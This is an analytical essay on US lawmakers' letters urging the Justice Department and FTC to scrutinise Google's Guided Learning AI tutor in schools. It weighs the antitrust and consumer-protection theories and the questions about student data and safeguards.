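The lawmakers' request to the Justice Department is open to the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp's objection that no rival loses a sale when a school wants no AI. The lawmakers tried to answer this by identifying sellers who might lose business. In their letter, quoted in The Vindicator's *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), they accuse Google of using its dominance in search to "leap-frog the many other competitors" in AI tutoring by forcing Guided Learning into Google Classroom.

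This is a better theory than the general charge of coercion, because companies that sell AI tutors to schools could lose business to a free one from Google. But it doesn't fit the facts very well. Schools can leave Gemini in Classroom off and still use Search, so Google's power in search doesn't force the tutor on them. The theory would better fit the version of Guided Learning that Google is planning for Search, which schools could refuse only by filtering the search engine or giving it up.

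The request to the FTC is more likely to lead to action. To show that a practice is unfair to consumers, the agency must show that it is likely to cause substantial injury, that people can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. The agency doesn't have to show harm to competition. A sixth grader can't easily avoid an AI Overview at the top of the results when searching for homework. The injury would be harder to prove, for the same reasons as in the parents' lawsuit. The privacy question is also fair, since Google's promises about school data don't clearly cover what students type into AI Mode.

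The lawmakers wrote that Google is treating students as "guinea pigs" at taxpayers' expense, citing its admission that it is still refining Guided Learning. This complaint weakened their case, because every software company keeps refining its products and schools would have more reason to worry if Google had stopped. They could have objected instead that Google announced Guided Learning for Search before it had any results from schools.

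Balint, Casar and Jayapal also wrote to Pichai that day. They told him to "allow students access to search without requiring AI capability", and asked what data Google's education tools collect and how the company protects students from cognitive decline, emotional dependence and poor academic performance. A group of people newly elected to Congress sent Google a separate letter, according to a news release from Casar's office carried by Targeted News Service.

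None of these letters establishes that Google broke the law, and none requires the Justice Department or the FTC to open a case. Neither agency is known to have opened one by December 3. The letters to Pichai might get a response sooner, because Google could answer the questions about data and safeguards without admitting to anything, and parents have been asking many of the same questions for months.
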